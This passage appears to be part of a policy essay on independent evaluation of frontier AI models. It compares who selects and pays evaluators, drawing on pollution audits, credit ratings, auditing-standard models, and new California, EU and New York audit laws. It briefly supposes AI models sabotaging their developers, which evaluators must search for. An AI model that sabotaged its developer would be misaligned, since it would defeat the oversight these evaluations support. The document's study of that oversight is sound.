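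But the example leaves out effort. An evaluator with a guaranteed fee, whose work nobody can check, has little financial reason to look hard for problems. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depended on each other: without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and carried on as before, or taken payments from plants on the side. They couldn't test this, because the plants under the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but eligibility for it wasn't random. An AI evaluation scheme that copied only the assignment and central payment would rely on a combination that the experiment didn't test.

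The dishonesty in Gujarat was also fairly crude. AI evaluators are more likely to lean towards a developer without noticing, and an experiment that stopped people from inventing numbers provides little evidence about that kind of bias. The mock lawsuit over the traffic accident is more relevant, since participants judged more fairly when they read the evidence before they were given a side. An assigned evaluator might similarly find it easier to stay impartial, although months of working with the developer's staff could still bias it towards the developer.

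In the pollution study, plants cleaned up where the regulator was likely to punish them, so more honest reports on AI models may change little unless somebody acts on them.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies provide evidence from a change in the other direction. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the issuers, meaning the companies and public bodies that sell the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie explain, so for four years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard and Poor's for ratings of the same bonds.

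*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while investors paid it. Once issuers paid, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that promised higher fees, where the agency had more to gain by pleasing the issuer, or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a favour. A general change in Standard and Poor's methods would not obviously have produced that pattern.

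This evidence comes from one change by one agency, and comparing agencies can't show whose ratings were more accurate. Standard and Poor's could have been too harsh when investors paid. But Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

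An investor who already owns a bond, like the bond's issuer, would presumably want it to have a high rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that the client's position can bias investor-paid ratings, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who are likely to scrutinise the ratings. Changing who pays therefore changes whom the evaluator wants to please. An evaluator paid by an AI developer's customers might be lenient towards a product that those customers had already built their businesses around.

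Credit ratings are a relatively favourable case for third-party evaluation, because a bond eventually defaults or doesn't, and different agencies' ratings now agree almost perfectly. If changing who pays the agency could shift even these ratings, it could probably shift verdicts about AI at least as much.

### Who chooses and who pays in AI

AI evaluators could work under any of six arrangements, some of which exist already:

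| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Donations | The developer, by granting access | Donors | METR |
| Government evaluator | A government, often with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | UK AISI |
| Pooled fund | A lottery or an administrator | A central pool | The Gujarat experiment |
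| Licensed bodies | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | California's new law |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, once the developer has chosen an insurer | The developer, through its premium | A proposal |

Who appoints the evaluator may matter more than who pays, although the debate is usually about payment. A donor can pay for the whole evaluation while the developer still decides who carries it out.

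### When the developer pays

Anthropic pays Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator. There is a decent case for such payments. The company that creates the risk bears the cost of examining it, funding grows with the industry, and the evaluator can afford to hire specialists who would otherwise work for the developers. The report can also be free to everyone, whereas customers who paid for it might keep it to themselves. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that credit ratings paid for by issuers give the market a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings, despite the potential conflict of interest. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This is useful evidence that the ratings contained information, but ratings can rank securities correctly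 and still be too generous to all of them.

The evaluation fee may not be Accenture's largest tie to Anthropic, since Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's tools to large companies. If that partnership is worth more than the evaluation, it adds more to the incumbency value (what Accenture would lose with the client), and a rule that covers only the fee would miss most of the problem. Accenture does have a reason not to be lenient, because it is a very large firm and could lose many other clients if somebody exposed a lenient report. But the staff on the project, or the people who run the partnership, may have more at stake in keeping Anthropic as a client than the firm does.

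A developer has the most room for evaluator shopping when it both chooses and pays the evaluator. It can ask several firms how they would approach the work and hire the one whose approach it likes. Customers can't easily tell whether it chose that firm for its expertise or for its lenient criteria.

Almost every other industry has accepted this risk. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The alternatives may be hard to run, or companies that want to keep choosing their auditors may be effective lobbyists.

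### Donors and governments

Developers give METR access to their models and free use of them, but METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. In six months of 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so that is more than $1.4 million per person, though donors may pay it over several years. This funding lets METR turn down any developer's money and spend months on questions that no customer would pay to have answered.

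METR is funded by donations but still needs developers' cooperation. Of the 22 risk assessments and reviews on its list, it describes 19 as partnerships. The other three, for which METR reports no company involvement, all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. Donations can pay for an evaluation that a developer doesn't want, but only if the developer has already made the model available. An evaluator with a few large donors may also depend on them as much as it would on a few large clients.

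Donations make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator, because the developer can't tempt evaluators with a fee. But it can still choose which donor-funded evaluators to give access to, and those with the best access will probably attract more donations. To prevent this, donors could promise to keep funding an evaluator that loses access after a harsh report.

Government evaluators have no client fees to lose, and elected politicians can hold them to account. They may also be able to work with classified information about weapons. Legislatures could give them a legal right of access to developers, which donors cannot give the evaluators they fund. Without that right, government evaluators face the same access problem as METR, and a developer that operates in several countries may be able to choose which government tests its model first.

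The main objection to evaluation by a government institute is that governments also want things from developers, such as investment, tax revenue and military tools. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and speed. Government inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors after government inspections had apparently failed to enforce the pollution limits. A government institute is probably most useful for dangers such as biological weapons, where it knows things that private evaluators don't, and as a check on private evaluators' work.

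### A pooled fund with random assignment

A pooled fund would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. Developers could pay a levy based on their revenue or computing power, and an administrator would assign a qualified evaluator to each developer by lottery. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A pooled fund does this most directly, because a developer could not dismiss its evaluator or withhold the evaluator's fee.

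Assigning evaluators by lottery stops a developer from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose five of ten evaluators would clear a borderline model and the other five would not. A developer that knows the evaluators well and can choose among them will always get its model cleared, but under a lottery it has a 50% chance. The verdict still depends on which evaluator does the work, because no standard sets how strict they should be.

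Random assignment also makes lenient evaluators easier to detect when verdicts are hard to compare. If developers choose their evaluators, an evaluator that clears nearly everyone may be lenient or may have careful clients. A lottery gives every evaluator a similar mix of clients in the long run, so an unusually high clearance rate is evidence of leniency. But in frontier AI, clearance rates could take years to become meaningful, because an evaluator might assess only three models a year.

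Unlike someone measuring smoke, a frontier evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems, so a new lottery for every model would waste a lot of work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive, and a term of two or three years would make sense here. Few evaluators have the skills and security for the work, and some of them specialise, so the lottery might have only two or three names in it. Developers will also object to admitting somebody they haven't vetted. They could be allowed to refuse an evaluator for stated reasons such as poor security, as long as the administrator judges whether the reasons are good.

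The administrator would then hold much of the power that developers hold now. If developers ran the fund, they could fill the list the lottery draws from with lenient evaluators. The Gujarat experiment offers little guidance on who should run the fund, because the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors themselves.

### Licensed bodies that compete for clients

Under a licensing scheme, the state sets safety outcomes and approves private bodies to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's for "private governance", which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the laboratories do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say private bodies are closer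 to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their methods.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay these bodies, giving them a financial reason to relax their standards. Competition leads evaluators to offer what developers want. A developer that wants a credible report will choose a rigorous evaluator, but one that just needs a certificate will choose a fast, cheap evaluator that asks few questions.

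Gujarat's old system was much like this. The state certified the auditors and set the limits, and the auditors competed for clients, which pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that Gujarat's regulator only skimmed most audit reports, whereas a serious licensing authority would withdraw licences. Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

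An authority can withdraw an evaluator's licence for leniency only if it can recognise leniency. If it sets a measurable outcome, it can use back-checks to detect leniency. If it requires only "acceptable" risk, each evaluator will interpret the word differently, developers will learn whose interpretation is easiest to meet, and every certificate will carry the state's approval. Licensing could then make shopping for lenient evaluators worse, since customers may assume that all licensed evaluators are about equally strict. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Until those standards existed, it would also have difficulty recognising leniency.

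### Insurers with their own money at stake

AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay claims from its own capital, whereas an ordinary evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe may suffer only some embarrassment. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and to charge more for weak safeguards.

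Unlike the other arrangements, insurance also makes evaluators' verdicts comparable. Evaluators may use different tests and different words for risk, but insurers that offer the same cover each have to quote a price. Suppose three insurers ask for $2 million, $3 million and $6 million a year. The developer will probably take the lowest quote, which is a form of evaluator shopping, but that insurer will bear the cost if it has underestimated the risk. Insurers that are consistently too lenient should eventually lose money and either raise their prices or leave the market.

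This works best for harms that are frequent enough to reveal a mistake and small enough for an insurer to cover. Catastrophes are too rare and too large. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model contributes to a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million, so the insurer would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on prevention.

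Insurance claims also depend on the courts. If a victim can't show that a particular model caused the harm, the insurer pays nothing and has less reason to worry about that harm. Insurers may not want the business either. Brundage and colleagues note that some have asked regulators for a decision on excluding AI risks from their policies. A legal duty to buy insurance would achieve little if nobody sold policies that covered the worst cases, so a government would probably have to cover losses above some level. It would then need its own evaluation of those losses, since the insurer would no longer be paying for them.

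### What the law now provides

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the *independent verification organisation* (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for anyone who audits the controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. A developer that wants one can still choose its auditor.

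SB 813 expressly allows the developer to pay. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the party it assesses, but not any payment that depends on the results. It must also not depend on that party for operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from that party's control. These rules are sensible, but they leave a large gap, because a developer that can't promise a bonus for a favourable report can still give the next contract to whoever wrote the last favourable report. Market rates don't guarantee quality either, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest audit.

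The legislature also left the criteria open. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission and required the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed both provisions. The final law requires a state agency to identify and consider existing standards, while each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Developers may therefore be able to choose between IVOs with the same official status but quite different tests.

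Under an even earlier version of SB 813, if somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise (successive drafts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AI Frontiers wrote that SB 813 had failed, but a version without this presumption passed. A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive, and only if the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. This weaker legal benefit gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but also less reason to look for a lenient one.

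AB 1405 has the stricter independence rules. From 2029, a registered auditor may not:

- carry out an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- evaluate its own earlier work;
- assign anybody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months;
- negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, according to the summary of the bill at CalMatters.

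The last two rules cover recent jobs and job offers, which Bak-Coleman complained were missing from the evaluators' own voluntary conditions. The first could apply to a partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic, though someone would have to decide whether such a partnership could "reasonably" be expected to affect Accenture's judgment. It might also apply to free use of a developer's models. But AB 1405 may not apply at all to an embedded evaluation that examines a model's behaviour rather than the controls that state law requires. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

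Newsom has since tried to speed this up. In an executive order of 18 September, he directed the agency to publish the requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to open the register of auditors in 2027. He also requested recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside frontier developers. If California did that and assigned the IVOs itself, it would go well beyond SB 813, which lets developers choose their own.

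Connecticut's pilot programme lets its consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, so a developer that drops a strict evaluator has to replace it. The developer can still pick a more lenient one unless someone else makes the choice.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Unlike the White House Accord, it would be binding. AI Frontiers lists it among the schemes in which developers would typically choose and pay the body that certifies them. Reporting to a federal overseer would still make it riskier for a developer to switch to a more lenient IVO, because the overseer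 could see the change and read the previous IVO's reports.

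## Deciding how much a standard should fix

The new state laws deal with who may evaluate a developer but mostly leave open what the evaluator should demand. A binding standard would make a lenient report easier to expose and give developers less to gain from evaluator shopping, but some standards make evaluations worse. Economists have modelled this in financial audit, and their results depend on how strict and how vague the standard is, and on what an auditor loses by ignoring it.

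### When the standard is too strict

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models an audit market in which an auditor's liability depends on the auditing standard. *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2017) summarises the auditor's choice. She can comply with the standard and be completely protected from liability, or do less, which saves money but means she may have to pay damages. A stricter standard makes her do more work only as long as complying is the cheaper option. Beyond that point she stops complying, and may do less than she would have under a milder standard.

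To illustrate when an evaluator would stop complying with a standard, suppose that an evaluation lasting a days costs it $200 × a², so each day costs more than the one before, and that it expects to lose $200,000 if it falls short of the standard. A 20-day evaluation costs $80,000 and a 30-day one costs $180,000, so the evaluator would comply with a standard that required either. But a 35-day evaluation would cost $245,000, and the evaluator would rather take the loss. Once it decides not to comply, it might as well do no work in this simple version. A real auditor would still do some, because a better audit makes a costly error less likely.

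The auditor's wealth matters because investors who sue can't collect more than she has. In Dye's model, audit fees partly reflect the value of this potential claim. If the evaluator in the example could lose only $100,000, it wouldn't try to meet any standard above about 22 days. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* presents a model in which a higher standard also leads some of the less skilled auditors to do worse audits. A standard written with large, well-funded evaluators in mind could therefore make small evaluators' work worse.

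All this assumes that an evaluator can ignore the standard and stay in business. Gao and Zhang assume instead that a regulator can make every auditor comply. A licensing authority could come close to that if it checked evaluators' work and withdrew licences quickly.

### When the standard is vague

Willekens and Simunic (2007), in *Precision in auditing standards*, modeled an audit in which the auditor can't tell exactly what the standard requires. The company's directors and its auditor are both liable to investors and creditors for errors they negligently fail to catch. The directors decide how good an audit they want, and the auditor then decides how much effort to make. As the standard becomes less precise, the auditor at first works harder. Past a critical point she works less and risks violating the standard, and past a second point she makes no effort.

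The earlier example can show why effort rises and then falls. Suppose a court will decide after the event how many days the evaluation should have taken. Every number within a certain range is equally likely, and the average is always 20 days. The evaluator still loses $200,000 if it spent fewer days than the court decides it should have.

| Days the court might require | Evaluator's cheapest choice | Chance of falling short |
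|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | 20 days | 0% |
| 15 to 25 | 25 days | 0% |
| 12 to 28 | 28 days | 0% |
| 10 to 30 | 25 days | 25% |
| 5 to 35 | About 17 days | About 61% |

When the range is 15 to 25 days, each extra day within it reduces the chance of losing by 10 percentage points, which is worth $20,000. Even the 25th day costs only about $10,000, so the evaluator works all 25 days and removes the risk of losing. When the range is 5 to 35 days, each extra day within it reduces the chance by only about 3 points, which is worth less than $7,000. Removing all the risk is then too expensive, so the evaluator accepts some chance of losing.

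A little vagueness can therefore be useful, especially if the people writing the standard don't know how strict to make it. Gao and Zhang cite a result by Ye and Simunic that a perfectly precise standard is best when its writers can set the right level of strictness, but that a vague one can be better when they can't. For most questions of AI risk, standard writers can't yet set the right level.

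However, the extra effort in the table comes entirely from fear of losing $200,000. An evaluator that nobody can sue has no such reason to work 28 days instead of 20. Vague wording would then give the developer more room to argue without making the evaluator more careful. In Willekens and Simunic's model, directors stop wanting good financial reporting if their own legal duties become vague enough. The White House Accord has both problems, because its duties are vague and nobody can enforce them.

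### When liability is added to reputation

AI evaluators have reputations to lose but often little reason to fear lawsuits. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, found that making auditors liable as well does not always improve their work. In this model nobody knows how able the auditor is, including the auditor. If she approves a company's earnings and the company then does badly, the market lowers its estimate of her ability and her future fees fall. With liability, investors can also sue her, but they win only if her work fell below the standard, which a court can determine exactly.

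The effect of adding liability depends on the standard and the size of the damages:

- If the standard demands more than the auditor would have done to protect her reputation, she does better work.
- If the standard is lax and damages are high, nothing changes. She was already doing more than the standard required, and she continues.
- If the standard is lax and damages are low, her work gets worse, and she does slightly less than the standard requires.

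In Rothenberg's model, an auditor who used to exceed the standard can start to break it because she gains little from her hard work. The market expects that work and takes it into account when judging her, so she has to keep it up merely to avoid looking worse. She would be better off if everyone expected less, but she can't credibly promise to do less. Breaking the standard makes the lower quality credible, and she is willing to pay low damages for that.

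This depends on the market correctly inferring the auditor's effort, which hospitals and the public could hardly do for an AI evaluator. The model also covers a single period, and Rothenberg acknowledges that reputations often take several periods to form. The model probably depends too heavily on its assumptions to predict the effect of any particular law. But its warning is still useful, because a legislature is likely to agree on a low standard with small penalties when developers and evaluators both lobby it.

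### What precision costs

A precise standard would have drawbacks even if its strictness and penalties were right, because people change what they do once they know exactly what it says.

The audited party can tailor its conduct to the rule. If a model passes by answering fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous questions, a developer may train it until it answers 4.9% and then stop. Shunsuke Matsuno describes a model of this problem in *How Strategic Vagueness Helps Gatekeepers Offer Guidance Without Being Gamed* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). In the model, an auditor knows what a company should report but tolerates small deviations. If she tells the manager the exact figure, he inflates his report by as much as she will accept. She does better by telling him only that the right figure lies in a certain range. He then reports something close enough for her to accept, without learning her limit.

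The auditor in Matsuno's model knows the right answer and can veto the report. Most AI evaluators have no veto and may not know the right answer on questions such as sabotage. For narrower tests, though, Matsuno's model supports keeping the questions secret even when the scoring rules are public.

A precise standard can also turn evaluation into a checklist. Gao and Zhang cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US set up to regulate auditors after the scandals of the early 2000s. Its first major standard, in 2004, required unusually detailed tests of companies' internal controls, and many auditors thought much of the work was unnecessary. In 2007 the PCAOB conceded that such specific requirements could "contribute to a checklist approach to compliance" and replaced the standard with one that left more to auditors' judgment.

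Gao and Zhang's model shows how a checklist can make audits worse. Some auditors have little to fear from the courts and would otherwise do too little work, so a required minimum improves their audits. But the same minimum makes conscientious auditors carry out procedures they know are pointless in a particular case. It also makes expertise less valuable, because an auditor gains little from knowing where the risks are if she has to test everything anyway. In the model, a stricter standard always improves audit quality in the short run, but in the long run auditors invest less in expertise, and quality can fall while fees rise. A regulator that judged an AI standard by its first year could easily miss the later decline.

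Early rules can also preserve immature methods. Evaluators can defend using the official test more easily than using a better but unknown one. Even legal protection for auditors' judgment may not solve this. In *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors’ Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?*, Kang, Piercey and Trotman (2019) found in experiments that such a rule may push auditors further towards traditional procedures, although the auditors believed the innovative ones were more effective. Assurance from the firm's national office that the procedures were reasonable didn't help. In AI, methods become outdated much faster. If a law had made METR's time horizon the official measure of a model's abilities, METR would have had to certify a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't consider robust.

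Finally, the people who write the rule may favour themselves. In Rothenberg's model, investors always want stricter standards than auditors do, although concern for reputation can narrow the gap. Under the White House Accord, developers are to help write standards, and they have the same reason as those auditors to prefer lenient ones. Evaluators have interests too. A rule that every evaluation must last at least 20 days would protect the public from superficial work and established evaluators from cheaper competitors.

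### Two laws that required audits before the criteria were settled

The European Union and New York City have both required audits of digital systems without first defining a good result. The EU left the criteria largely to the companies and their auditors, while New York specified a calculation but no pass mark.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor concludes whether the company has met each of its duties. Some duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report on time. Others are much vaguer, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, which include harm to elections and to children.

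The European Commission added detailed rules for carrying out these audits, but the rules don't define how much harm to children is too much. Instead, the company tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor may criticise those benchmarks and still reach a positive conclusion, with comments. This has the same weakness as judging an AI developer by its own safety framework.

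It also makes the results hard to compare. The first reports came out in late 2024, from several audit firms. If one platform gets a positive conclusion on protecting children and another gets a negative one, the second may have treated children worse, set itself a harder benchmark or hired a stricter auditor. The overall opinions are even less informative, because one negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that published one document late can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that failed to deal with a serious risk.

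New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often:

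impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Any auditor with the same data should get the same answer, so the New York law avoids the worst of the disagreements seen among ESG raters. But it doesn't set a minimum acceptable ratio. US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, yet under the New York law an employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool.

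Even this precise calculation leaves room for discretion. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and someone has to decide which data to use. More importantly, the employer decides whether the law covers its software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers. Only 18 had published an audit, and 13 the notice that applicants are supposed to see. The others may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that their software was outside the law's definition, and an outsider can't tell which.

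Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. This would be similar to a developer approving only favourable reports for publication, except that here the law's definition made the selection possible.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law didn't clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled these questions among themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting data, and interviewees disagreed widely about what a legitimate auditor should do.

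New York's law has no pass mark, and adding one alone wouldn't have fixed much. With a threshold of 0.8, employers with scores near it would have had even more reason to decide that the law didn't cover them. The law's more basic gaps are in who must have an audit, who may do it and what data auditors get. Legislators could have filled those gaps without knowing how much bias is acceptable.

### What a standard for AI could fix now

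AI is in a similar position. Nobody can yet say with much authority how likely a model must be to sabotage its developer before the risk is too high, but a legislature doesn't need the answer to stop a developer from blocking an unfavourable report. A standard could already include rules such as these:

| Subject | A rule that needs no risk threshold |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every report states its criteria, the main alternatives, the days of testing and any access the developer refused |
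| Conflicts of interest | An evaluator may not have other business with the developer above a stated share of its revenue |
| Minimum access | The evaluator gets at least 20 working days, and a version of the model without its usual refusals, unless it explains why it needs less |
| Publication | The developer may redact information in listed categories but may not block the report |

Somebody would still have to choose a number or write a definition for each rule, and a figure such as 20 days or a share of revenue is somewhat arbitrary. But outsiders can check whether an evaluator complied, and a wrong number would do limited damage. If the rule says 20 days and 15 would have been enough, the developer loses a week. A risk threshold that is too lenient could do more damage, since people may rely on a dangerous model because it passed.

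In the earlier constructed example, these rules would make the evaluator somewhat more candid. Limiting the evaluator's other business with the developer makes the developer a less valuable client, equal minimum terms leave the developer less to gain from finding a more accommodating evaluator, and disclosure makes poor work easier to spot. An evaluator could still follow every rule and reach a lenient verdict, and readers would have to detect the leniency from its reasoning.

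The AI Evaluator Forum has written much of this down, in AEF-1 for single evaluations and in its September letter for embedded evaluators. Neither sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Both are voluntary, but California could give them some force by including similar terms in its requirements for independent verification organisations.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious standard for the audit process. It would include standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for the easiest auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Findings would apply only under stated conditions and would lapse if those conditions changed, for instance if the developer modified the model. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

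They also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which tell readers how much a given audit can establish:

| Level | What the audit involves | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that mostly examines a particular system and relies substantially on the developer's information | Now, as a baseline for frontier AI; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
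| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Progressively fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, continuous checks that could rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level indicates how far readers must trust the developer, not how safe the developer is. An excellent AAL-2 audit could conclude that a company is reckless. The levels are therefore useful before anyone agrees on risk thresholds, but they are also easy to misread. A customer who sees "AAL-2" in an advertisement may well take it for a safety grade, so a standard should require the level to appear next to the audit's verdict.

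Brundage and colleagues want a standard process with flexible tests. Auditors would choose their methods and could set their own metrics and criteria. This flexibility protects auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise", as they warn it could. But it doesn't solve the ESG problem, since two honest auditors could give the same developer opposite verdicts at the same assurance level. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing ultimately needs meaningful safety standards for developers as well. Until those exist, a reasonable compromise would be to let auditors choose their criteria but require them to publish those criteria before seeing the results.

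### Whether to wait

The case for waiting is strongest for the tests themselves. Methods change within months, which is why NIST's draft standard prescribes none. The field is also so small that a few organisations would write the rules for everyone else. Rules are often harder to remove than to introduce. The PCAOB needed three years to replace its standard on internal controls, even though it was regulating a profession more than a century old. A bad standard can also be worse than none if it makes people think the question is settled.

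On the other hand, norms are already forming without a standard. Brundage and colleagues point out that early norms on access and disclosure can determine what later regulation can realistically demand. If evaluators spend the next three years accepting approved lists of employees and developers' vetoes, those terms will start to look normal. In several other industries, independent scrutiny began only after major disasters, and supporters of early action want AI to have it before one occurs. Waiting won't necessarily improve the measurements either. Researchers can learn how far evaluators disagree only if several of them test the same models and publish comparable results, which few developers now arrange voluntarily.

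Gao and Zhang's model helps to separate the two arguments. In it, the best standard is stricter when auditors' interests differ more from the public's, and looser when the work is more complex. Frontier AI has serious conflicts of interest and very complex work, so the model gives reasons for both a stricter and a looser standard. But the complexity is mainly in the tests. Deciding how to search for hidden sabotage takes far more expertise than checking whether an evaluator sells other services to the developer, which takes very little. A strict rule on selling other services would not stop evaluators from using their judgment about how to search for sabotage.

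A standard could then add risk thresholds one at a time, as measurements become good enough to support them. The back-checks in Gujarat suggest a way to check whether they are. Two teams would test the same model without consulting each other, and researchers would see how often both estimates fell on the same side of a proposed threshold. Suppose the teams' estimates of a model's time horizon usually agree to within a factor of two, and the proposed threshold is 40 hours. An estimate of 15 hours is then safely below the threshold and one of 100 hours is safely above it, but if one team estimates 30 hours, the other might easily have found 50. The standard could require a second evaluation for any estimate between 20 and 80 hours, and keep the stricter safeguards in place until both teams had reported. If most new models fell in that range, the threshold would have been introduced too early.
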